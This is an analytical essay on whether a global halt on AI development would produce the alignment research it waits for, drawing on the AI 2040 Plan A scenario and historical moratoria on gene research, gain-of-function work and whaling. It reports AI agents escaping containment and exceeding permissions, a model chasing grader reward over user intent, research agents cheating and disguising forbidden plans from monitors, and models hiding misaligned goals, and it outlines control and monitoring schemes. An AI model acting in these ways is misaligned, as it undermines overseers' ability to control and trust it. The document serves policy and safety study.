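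A mature alignment science could also be a set of methods with a record of success, and there has been some progress toward that. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* suggests that OpenAI fixed only the symptom it was measuring. It notes that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether the internet was off limits. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Astra's successor often aims at whatever an AI grader will reward instead of what the user wanted. Even a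 perfect record would be weak evidence about systems that people couldn't correct, because it would come from systems they still could.

Mathematical guarantees would be better than test results because they would also cover untested situations. So far, researchers have proved very little about how neural networks behave. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proved a minimum accuracy for tiny networks trained only to pick the largest number in a short list. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the honesty of a large language model.

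During a halt, alignment science could build a record of success only on systems up to roughly today's level of capability, because people wouldn't have built more capable ones. Theory and proof don't have this limit in principle, but they are much further from maturity.

### Whether safety research needs stronger systems

Bostrom expects safety research to go faster with stronger systems, and there are two good reasons to agree. The first is that some failures barely show in weak systems. Chen and colleagues note that a failure can be too minor in today's models for anyone to have written a test for it, yet become dangerous in a later model. The second is that stronger systems can do more of the research themselves.

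*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives a more detailed case for pausing late. It summarises rough notes by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen on what a responsible AI company should do with a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors. They think the company should continue until its AIs can take over both AI development and safety work, then spend most of the lead on a pause. The later the pause, the more research the AIs can do in each month. Greenblatt and Larsen do not think this plan is safe, and say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

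This argument mostly depends on time being scarce. A company with six months to spare should use them when research would progress fastest, but time is not scarce for a world that has agreed to stop for thirty years. The point about unseen failures is harder to answer, because researchers can't find a problem in a weak model that doesn't have it, however long they look.

But researchers may learn less from stronger systems than they hope. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that a very capable model with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to. Experiments on weak models can also mislead researchers, but not because the model is deliberately shaping the results. Tests may therefore be least reliable for the systems whose failures matter most.

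Both sides can accept all this, but they disagree about whether there is a level of ability at which an AI shows the decisive problems but can't yet escape or fool the people studying it. If Scher and colleagues are right that the toughest problems appear only beyond that level, building AIs closer to it will help researchers little, and they will have to rely on theory anyway. The AI Futures Project is betting that AIs about as good as the top human experts would be both useful and containable.

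The Hugging Face incident counts somewhat against that bet, because OpenAI's agents escaped containment even though they were far short of superintelligence. But a laboratory that, unlike OpenAI, had no competitors to keep up with could take much stricter precautions.

### What researchers could do with existing models

A halt on MIRI's terms would leave a lot of practical research legal. Chen and colleagues trained each of their models for about thirty minutes on one H200 chip. Even at the chip's peak speed, that is only about 2 × 10^18 operations, or about 1/50,000 of what the MIRI draft would allow for further training of an older model. They tested 1,601 methods, and the combined total would still be below the level at which a single training run needs approval.

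Researchers could also continue interpretability work on today's models, using their weights and internal activity to find out what they are computing and why. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one of the company's smaller models arrived at particular answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Companies replace their models much faster than anyone can explain them, so a halt would give researchers their first chance to catch up.

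Other programmes are meant for systems above human level from the start. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but its owners trained it by marking its answers against what they could see. That training gives the same reward to an AI that reports the truth and one that reports what the owners would believe, because their answers differ only when the owners are fooled. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to every solution they considered.

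Another line of work tries to extend what a human judge can check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a person. Their argument draws on complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they require. A judge with limited time can check one AI's solutions to a class of problems called NP, such as making a timetable without clashes. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can reach correct answers to a class called PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is far larger. The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the last, simplest step, but real judges do. A dishonest debater might also win with an argument so tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw. Researchers can investigate both problems with existing models.

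UK AISI, the British institute that tested Astra, is asking for related work on overseeing AIs that do AI research, including on tasks with no single verifiable answer, such as giving research advice.

MIRI's theoretical work included *Corrigibility* (2015), in which Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would let people shut an AI down without giving it a reason to resist or provoke the shutdown. None of the goals they considered met all their requirements. This sort of research needs very little computing power. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario thinks computing power will be "basically useless" to researchers of MIRI's kind for a few more decades, and would be happy to see less of it.

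Alignment research could continue during a halt, although theory alone has been slow. MIRI shifted its focus to policy in 2024 because it thought technical research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. A halt would provide the time, but theorists might still be working on the wrong problems. They can test their ideas on existing models, but those models may differ from a superintelligence in ways that matter. Kokotajlo thinks that even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research.

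Understanding AI also conflicts with holding it back. A theory that explained how training gives a model its goals would probably help people train more capable models too. Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, officials would have to decide who could read it. The field might be unable to freely publish some of its most valuable alignment results, which would make them harder for outsiders to criticise.

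### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks there is a better way to use the time. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is by Kokotajlo, Larsen, Greenblatt, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland, according to the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about governments, since it assumes they follow the project's advice. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, gives a fuller account in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

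In the late 2020s the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They find about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that both countries can inspect. Their companies resume training stronger models in the early 2030s, but only up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together. AI companies must publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can check the work and nobody gains much by racing ahead in secret. The governments also try to get most progress from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, rather than from better algorithms.

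Around 2035, when AIs match the top human experts at almost everything, the governments stop raising the ceiling. The next stage is the main difference from MIRI's plan, because these AIs then do most of the work on alignment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* divides the strategy into four stages:

1. Developers keep the AIs under control without assuming that they are trustworthy. Independently trained AIs watch one another, and teams of attackers keep testing the defences.
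2. Researchers use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to make the AIs honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation.
3. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, possibly much faster than people can think.
4. They develop a kind of AI that people can understand more reliably, or even prove to be safe.

Under the control measures Alexander describes, guards search people for storage devices as they enter and leave the data centres, and network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Reviewers read the AIs' written reasoning. Researchers also build some misaligned AIs on purpose, under extreme precautions, to find out whether they could break out. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, but thinks that with enough care they would contain an AI at the level of a human expert.

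By 2038, in the scenario, engineers can set an AI's goals directly in its weights, which nobody can do today. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, people give the AIs final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep running everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says that this pace was chosen to suit the story, and that if the aligned AIs said they needed until 2100 to be certain, people should give them that time. He writes of spending about ten years on alignment with expert-level AIs, but the scenario's dates allow about five.

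Plan A would be a strange slowdown in which economic output roughly doubles each year, AIs and robots do most of the work, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" from the proceeds. This abundance should make the pause easier to bear, since people already getting cures and cheap goods from AI have less reason to demand superintelligence.

Kokotajlo's case for the plan depends on the size of the workforce. A billion AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people would do a hundred billion researcher-years of work every year. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that they could solve the remaining problems in a few years if they were aligned and not deceiving anyone.

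But people would have to trust that work before they could use it. If 10,000 human experts spent all five years checking it, each expert would have to cover ten million years of AI research per year. Greenblatt and Larsen see the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They expect that beyond a certain point smarter AIs would not speed up safety research, because they would have to wait for people to understand what they had done. Other AIs could do much of the checking, but people would then need to know that those AIs were honest. Plan A proposes using controlled AIs to make more trustworthy ones, and only then handing the trustworthy ones the bulk of the research. That is sensible, but it requires people to solve a good part of the alignment problem before they get most of the promised help.

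The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. It would then be much like MIRI's halt, but with far more capable AIs in use and far more chips. If the agreement collapsed, the countries would be expected to destroy the data centres built since it was made, so that a new race would start roughly where the old one stopped.

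### The full shutdown its authors call Plan S

The scenario also briefly sketches a nearly complete shutdown, called Plan S. All the major nations ban AI research, and computer scientists come to regard it as biologists regard human cloning. Progress continues, but at least ten times more slowly. The ban has no set end date. Plan S is therefore much closer to what MIRI wants.

*Executive summary*, an outside summary of the scenario, gives two reasons why the scenario's authors prefer Plan A to a complete pause. They expect a complete pause to collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment than the present, and they think some secret projects would survive and become more dangerous the longer it lasted. Both reasons mainly concern whether the halt would hold. If it did, they would lose most of their force, leaving a disagreement about whether people could use the time well.

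The AI Futures Project doesn't strongly prefer Plan A. In a reply to a critic, it called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Another commenter suggested destroying the factories and machines that make advanced chips, so that a race would take ten to twenty years to restart if the agreement broke down. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden stock of chips would give its owner a much bigger advantage if few other chips existed.

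In the same discussion, one commenter asked why Plan S left out human enhancement, suggesting that this could be what the extra decades were for. Kokotajlo replied that enhancement was only one of several ways the world might become better prepared, along with better public debate and reliable lie detectors, and that enhanced children might race to build superintelligence faster. The commenter suspected that their real disagreement was about how hard alignment is, and suggested that we could be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon.

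If alignment is that hard, Plan A's five years with expert-level AIs would probably end in an extension or a mistake. If it is a long list of fairly ordinary research problems, a workforce of a billion might solve them quickly, and holding AI at today's level for decades would waste a lot of time.

### How well AIs do alignment research now

Some evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked AI agents to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and carrying out disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, saw the score and tried again. The score combined three to five tests and gave a method no credit unless it improved all of them. A further test, which the agents never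 saw, checked whether the improvement was real.

The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to the hidden tests and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But considerable failures remained. In two of the sycophancy runs, for example, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

The agents also beat human researchers, though under different conditions. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because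 the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Their last experiment is the most relevant to Plan A, because a slightly weaker AI worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about sixty hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could only write training data, and its best attempt used about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

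Researchers could use this immediately if a halt began now, since it requires only existing models and little computing power. It is unclear how far it extends. The agents succeeded because someone had already named each failure and built tests for it. In a trial where they could optimise against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous in such work because flawed human judgment lets their errors through.

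The agents also sometimes cheated, and monitors caught them in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the reported results came from cheating. The agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, but a more capable agent with a stronger interest in the outcome might.

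Research without a score needs somebody to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AIs can do this. They had an AI write safety research proposals, asked experienced researchers to rate them, and kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and one proposal had scored at least two points higher out of five. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, picked the higher-rated proposal 60% of the time. Random guessing would get 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would get 77%.

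With so few pairs, the error is about ten percentage points either way, so the scores can't reliably rank the models. But nearly all of them were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at other work. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

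A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a fair chance. The researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might well give better answers in a longer test. The researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and 68% afterward when counting only confident judgments. Researchers in a mature science would presumably agree more often about which experiments were worth doing.

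Studies of AIs' research ability outside alignment support the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers later published. Experts judging blind found the AI proposals nearly as well presented but much less likely to succeed. The ideas that no human had pursued scored worst, so they were probably not overlooked discoveries. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise flawed machine-learning proposals, found that current models are persistently too optimistic. Both weaknesses, which Yudkowsky and Soares also see in alchemists, are a problem for anyone who wants AIs to write and review alignment proposals.

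### Why computer-checked proofs are different

AIs can now solve famous problems in mathematics but are poor at judging research. This difference is largely because a mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Because Lean checks every step of a proof, the mathematician's honesty and judgment hardly matter. An AI can produce a thousand wrong proofs, or even try to deceive its users, and Lean will reject every proof with a faulty step. People only need to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted. So an AI with poor judgment can still make great discoveries if it has enough attempts.

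No comparable program can check whether an alignment method will work on a superintelligence. A test on a weaker model shows only that the method works on that model, so someone has to judge whether it will also work on a superintelligence. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is sound, and that a judge is right about each proposal 60% of the time. Out of a hundred proposals, the judge will accept about forty unsound ones and have a 60% chance of accepting the sound one, so only about 1.5% of the accepted proposals will be sound. A judge who is right 77% of the time raises this to about 3%. These figures are only an illustration, because *TASTE* measures preferences between pairs, not soundness. Adding more proposals would not change the proportion that are sound, but adding more judges would raise it, though only if they made different mistakes.

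AIs that are good at proofs could still greatly speed up theoretical alignment work. Theorists working on debate or on a safe off-switch could state a conjecture and get an answer within days, so a halt that began now would give them far better tools than MIRI had in 2015. But they have to state the problem mathematically before they can use those tools. A proof that a system will never deceive its makers needs a definition of deception and a description of the system and its surroundings. If the definition leaves out some kind of deception, the system can still deceive people despite a flawless proof. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the definition, but people have to judge whether the definition is right.

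## Whether a halt produces what it waits for

Producing enhanced researchers, emulated brains and a science of alignment would take years, which a halt would provide. It would also take money, skilled people and urgency. Much of the money, many of the people and most of the urgency currently come from the race to build superintelligence, which a halt would stop.

### Money, people and urgency

AI companies fund much of today's alignment research from the same sales and investment that fund stronger models. How much of that money would disappear depends on the kind of halt. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep selling their existing models and would save the cost of training new ones, so some might even become more profitable for a while. But investors have been paying for the prospect of far more capable AI, and many of them would leave. The companies would also have less reason to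 spend on alignment. They need their next model to be safe enough to sell, but nobody would buy research on controlling a superintelligence if nobody may build one. Yudkowsky and Soares want a harsher halt, writing in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division "can't exist", in which case their research budgets would disappear too.

Bostrom points out that campaigns for a pause might increase funding for safety research, because the research would look like a more acceptable alternative to pausing. But that benefit depends on the campaign failing, since nobody needs an alternative once a halt is in force.

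Governments could easily afford to replace the money, but they would have to decide to do it. Two thousand researchers at $500,000 a year each, including their equipment, would cost $1 billion a year, far less than the companies now spend on AI.

The supply of people looks more promising. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety. If a halt put all 5,000 out of work and one in five moved into safety research, the field would almost triple. Many of them would be less useful than that suggests, because experience training enormous models is not much help with alignment theory. Others would go into finance or robotics.

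The draft might also deter some people from alignment research. To enforce the research ban, its inspectors could interview people who work in areas close to the restricted research, track their jobs, and place American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from the restricted research. Alignment is about as close to that research as a field can be. A young mathematician who had never worked on AI could come under this monitoring by joining an alignment laboratory, and could avoid it by choosing almost any other branch of mathematics. A thirty-year halt would need a steady supply of such newcomers, since most of the people who started the work would retire before it ended.

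Scher and colleagues consider what would happen to the displaced researchers. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. It is a good precedent for stopping experts from selling their skills to the wrong buyer. But the centre only had to keep its scientists busy, whereas a waiting period also needs its researchers to succeed in their research.

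Urgency is harder to replace than money. Many people work on alignment because they think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and a successful halt would remove that reason. Some pressure would remain, because the halt might fail and people would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, but neither would give a research group a deadline. The draft's review conferences would examine every three years whether the agreement was working, but nobody would have to report to them on progress in alignment.

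### Which proposals include a programme

The March 2023 open letter proposed a pause of only six months, during which laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules and governments would fund technical safety research. The October 2025 call for a prohibition proposed a much longer halt but included no programme of work for it.

The MIRI draft falls in between. Its articles give the coalition's technical body seven divisions for work such as tracking chips, controlling research and legal compliance, but none of them does alignment research. The articles require research only on better ways to monitor chips. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start funding safety research now. In another, they describe a fifth stage in which the world "directs capacity" towards alignment and the other obstacles to safe superintelligence, but they give no budget,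 institution or date for that stage.

Their reasonable defence is that the draft is an arms-control agreement and that they expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the problem. The United States and China could sign a research treaty alongside it. But the halt would not depend on that second treaty, so governments could stop AI development and never address the rest of the problem.

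Yudkowsky and Soares think human enhancement deserves far more investment than it gets. They offer a contact form and introductions between funders, researchers and policymakers. Plan A has the least trouble with funding, because AI companies would keep developing AI and retain their revenue and staff. But this would also leave much more of the danger in place.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

Earlier moratoria give some idea of what people do with a pause. The most famous concerned recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. By 1973 scientists could put it into E. coli, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some worried about creating a new disease or spreading genes that cause cancer. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One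 gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other linked the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed" to stop the molecules spreading, and it turned out to matter a great deal that either condition was enough to end it. Berg and colleagues also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

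Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The meeting took place on schedule in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists, a few lawyers and sixteen journalists. After four days, most participants agreed that the research, which had been paused for seven months, should resume under strict rules.

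That was too short to find out how dangerous the experiments were, and the pause itself was an obstacle. Philippe Kourilsky, who was at Asilomar, described the problem as "concentric circles of ignorance", in a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*. Nobody could measure the hazards without doing some of the experiments. (The dispute over whether safety research needs stronger AI systems has the same structure.)

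The scientists got around this with the second half of Berg's condition. They matched the strictness of containment to each experiment's estimated risk, and accepted that the estimates would be intuitive at first. The NIH turned this approach into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The most dangerous work required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required a weakened strain of E. coli, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

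Evidence that the dangers were minimal came over the next few years, after the research had resumed, some of it from the type of experiment the moratorium had stopped. NIH researchers working in a maximum-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into E. coli and reported in 1979 that the bacteria did not infect mice that ate them.

The pause on recombinant DNA research ended once it had produced safety rules. Knowledge of how dangerous the research was came too late to affect that decision. Had the research been as dangerous as some people feared, the Asilomar conference would probably have reached the same conclusion, and safety would have depended entirely on containment.

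It also helped that the scientists who had stopped their experiments wanted to resume them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how Francis Black of Yale complained at a 1973 meeting that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. Scientists with experiments waiting had good reason to come to the February meeting with workable rules.

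### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial ones make a virus deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. In 2011 two laboratories announced they had made bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October that year the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals through the air. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. It applied only to federal money, although the White House asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects at first and later exempted ten.

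This time the government did commission work for the pause. It hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for recommendations. Gryphon finished its report, about a thousand pages long, in 2016. The company could compare an enhanced virus with its natural relatives but could not estimate how often either would escape, because there was too little good data on human error in laboratories. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

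On 19 December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel would review the riskiest proposals before the department funded them. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, without waiting for the missing data. The assessment had been ready for more than a year and a half, and officials had spent most of that time on procedure.

The analysis helped to narrow the set of experiments that needed review, but it did not settle whether anyone should do them. The question came back after the covid pandemic, amid a bitter argument over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Officials had ended the first pause because they trusted a review process, but a later government did not trust it. On 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter policy from the previous administration was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for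 dangerous gain-of-function research again. The suspension was to last at least until the White House had written another policy, which was due within 120 days. The order described the dangers in general terms and cited no new measurement of them.

### Commercial whaling, from 1982

The whaling moratorium is the most worrying precedent for anyone who wants a halt to end. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which member countries regulate whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required it to keep the rule under review on "the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification", but did not specify what result would end the ban.

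The scientists did most of what was asked of them. The Commission's Scientific Committee assessed several of the main stocks around 1990 and developed a cautious formula for setting catches, which needed only estimates of a stock's size and records of past catches. The formula allowed no catch from a stock below 54% of its original size. The committee tested it in computer simulations covering a hundred years, including cases where the data were badly wrong, and unanimously recommended it. When the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the formula in 1994 but would not use it until members agreed on an inspection system, which they never did.

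The International Whaling Commission's annual report for 1997–98 recorded that the zero catch limits were unchanged. The paragraph setting them was still in the *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019) more than twenty years later.

Opponents of whaling could reasonably argue for keeping the ban because a good formula was of limited use without inspectors. In the 1990s it emerged that Soviet fleets had concealed the killing of well over 100,000 whales. But many members also thought that killing whales was wrong however many there were. The ban had come out of what the California Coastal Commission (2010) calls a "significant global campaign" driven by public outrage, and most of the countries voting on it had no whaling industry and nothing to gain from lifting it. No stock assessment could have changed their minds, so the knowledge produced during the pause did not decide the outcome.

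Countries that wanted to hunt whales found other ways to do so. *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, a record kept by the University of Oregon, lists objections to the ban by Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru and Japan withdrew theirs. Norway and Russia did not, so the ban does not bind them, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the same year.

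### How much these cases can tell us about AI

These three cases show that a pause can end without the knowledge it was meant to wait for, and that it can continue after that knowledge has arrived. They can't give us a probability that a halt on AI would succeed, and choosing other cases, such as the moratorium on heritable genome editing, might give a different impression.

These cases differ greatly from AI, and the differences do not all support the same conclusion. Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging case, but it depended on containment that people could design within months and improve as they learned. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive a first mistake with superintelligence to learn from it. A meeting of AI researchers that followed Asilomar's example, and agreed on good rules instead of answering the safety question, would then be making the error the halt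 was meant to prevent. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) also contrasts Asilomar, which was the work of individual scientists, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states. An AI halt would be more like the whaling moratorium in this respect, because it too would be an agreement between states.

The pressure to lift an AI halt should be far stronger than the pressure to lift the whaling moratorium. Few people miss whale meat, but hundreds of millions might want the medicines and wealth that superintelligence could bring. The pressure would come from countries that supported the halt as well as those that opposed it.

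In all three cases, stopping was not enough, and someone had to work to produce the knowledge. Scientists learned that recombinant DNA was fairly safe by experimenting with it, Gryphon wrote its report because the government paid for it, and the whaling formula came from a committee assigned to produce one. Anyone designing a halt should be able to say who will produce the knowledge needed to end it.

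### A sudden jump when the halt ends

The end of a halt could be dangerous even if everyone complied and the research went well. If chips and algorithms had improved in the meantime, developers could use all the improvements at once. Bostrom warns that the resulting leap could be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. In the extreme case, the halt would last until somebody could build superintelligence on an ordinary computer, and no government could then control it.

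The MIRI draft addresses this by restricting research on both algorithms and AI chips. How well that works depends on how much progress continues despite the restrictions. The table shows the total saving in computation if some share of the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency continued during a halt.

| Share of algorithmic progress that continues | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
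| 10% | 3 times | 27 times |
| 50% | 243 times | 14 million times |
| 100% | 59,000 times | 200 trillion times |

Progress would surely run into limits long before the largest of these figures, so the smaller ones are more useful. After thirty years, a ban that stopped nine-tenths of the research would leave only three years' worth of progress to be released, which a careful government could probably manage, while a ban that stopped half would leave fifteen years' worth. Scher and colleagues expect some progress despite the ban, and want the technical body to test new models regularly so that it can tighten the limits.

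Chips are a different problem, because the draft lets people keep the ones they have. By its own figures, 100,000 H100 chips could perform the largest permitted training run in under three hours. The day the limit ended, the same chips could start a hundred-day run about 860 times larger. Some of that increase would only return developers to the scale they had reached before the halt. But the capacity for a jump would exist from the start of the halt, and the draft's restrictions could only stop it from growing.

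The Executive Council could also shrink it through its cap on chip production, which is meant to stop any country from building up a stockpile and racing ahead after leaving the agreement. AI chips last only a few years, so setting the cap below the replacement rate would gradually reduce the world's stock, though it would somewhat disadvantage everyone using the permitted models.

Ordinary computers are harder to deal with. If the price of computing power halved every three years, the amount an owner may keep unmonitored would cost about $500 after thirty years, down from about $500,000. The draft would ban advances in making AI chips, but the same factories and processes make chips for phones. Stopping home computers from catching up would therefore hold back much of the electronics industry, while a ban loose enough to spare the industry would let Bostrom's extreme case come closer.

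The best reply is that the coalition could end a halt gradually, raising the training limit in small steps and testing the models at each one. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might keep the restrictions until a single, internationally monitored project exists to build superintelligence, so that no company would be racing to use the accumulated improvements. This works if governments end the halt by agreement. If the agreement collapsed, the restrictions would end all at once, and every year of accumulated progress would make the race more sudden.

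### A temporary halt that becomes permanent

The opposite danger is that the halt never ends. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. People often give far too much weight to something unpleasant that is about to happen, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. When the date for building superintelligence arrived, leaders might postpone it, and then postpone it again on the next date. This might even be rational for them, because people in power are seldom very old or very ill and may well benefit from waiting another few decades. By then, other people in the same position will have replaced them.

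Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this among rival companies or countries. He is more worried about an international body with broad discretion over timing, which is roughly what the MIRI draft would create. The agreement has no end date, and amending it takes a consensus of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep it in force by doing nothing. Scher and colleagues regard this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. But it could also let either government keep the limits in place after researchers develop a sound alignment method, if that government finds the method inconvenient.

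Japan could quit the Whaling Commission and go whaling, but a country that withdrew from the MIRI agreement would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could attack its data centres. These provisions are necessary if a single defector could kill everyone, but they also remove the main way countries have escaped moratoria that outlived their purpose.

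Bostrom expects a moratorium to be more likely to end on time if practical officials impose it than if it comes from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. This is a problem for advocates, because practical officials have shown little sign of imposing a worldwide halt unprompted. The kind of public anger that could bring one about might also keep it going, as it did with the ban on whaling.

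An expiry date would solve the problem of drift, since governments would have to act to continue the halt rather than to end it. But a deadlock between them would then end the halt, even if nobody yet knew how to build superintelligence safely. Anyone who thinks a premature attempt would probably kill everyone will prefer to risk waiting too long, because a later generation can still lift a ban. Bostrom points out, however, that each later generation may reason the same way.

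A milder remedy would be to leave the halt without an expiry date but require its members to publish, at every three-yearly review, how much they had spent on the awaited research and what it had achieved. This would not force anyone to lift the ban, but it would make it harder to call the ban temporary while nobody was working to end it. It would also give the researchers, who presumably want their work used, a regular chance to say they were ready.

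## What evidence would justify lifting the ban

Regular reports on the awaited research would show governments whether it was advancing. To judge whether it had advanced far enough, they would also need a condition for relaxing the ban. Campaigners and researchers have suggested several, most of them only a few words long.

### The conditions proposed so far

The best-known conditions for lifting a ban are in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released in October 2025. Its first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the full text, a single sentence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing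 superintelligence, "not lifted before" the world meets two conditions. Scientists must broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public must strongly support going ahead, which the statement calls "buy-in".

The words "not lifted before" make these minimum requirements. Governments could meet both and still keep the ban, or add conditions of their own.

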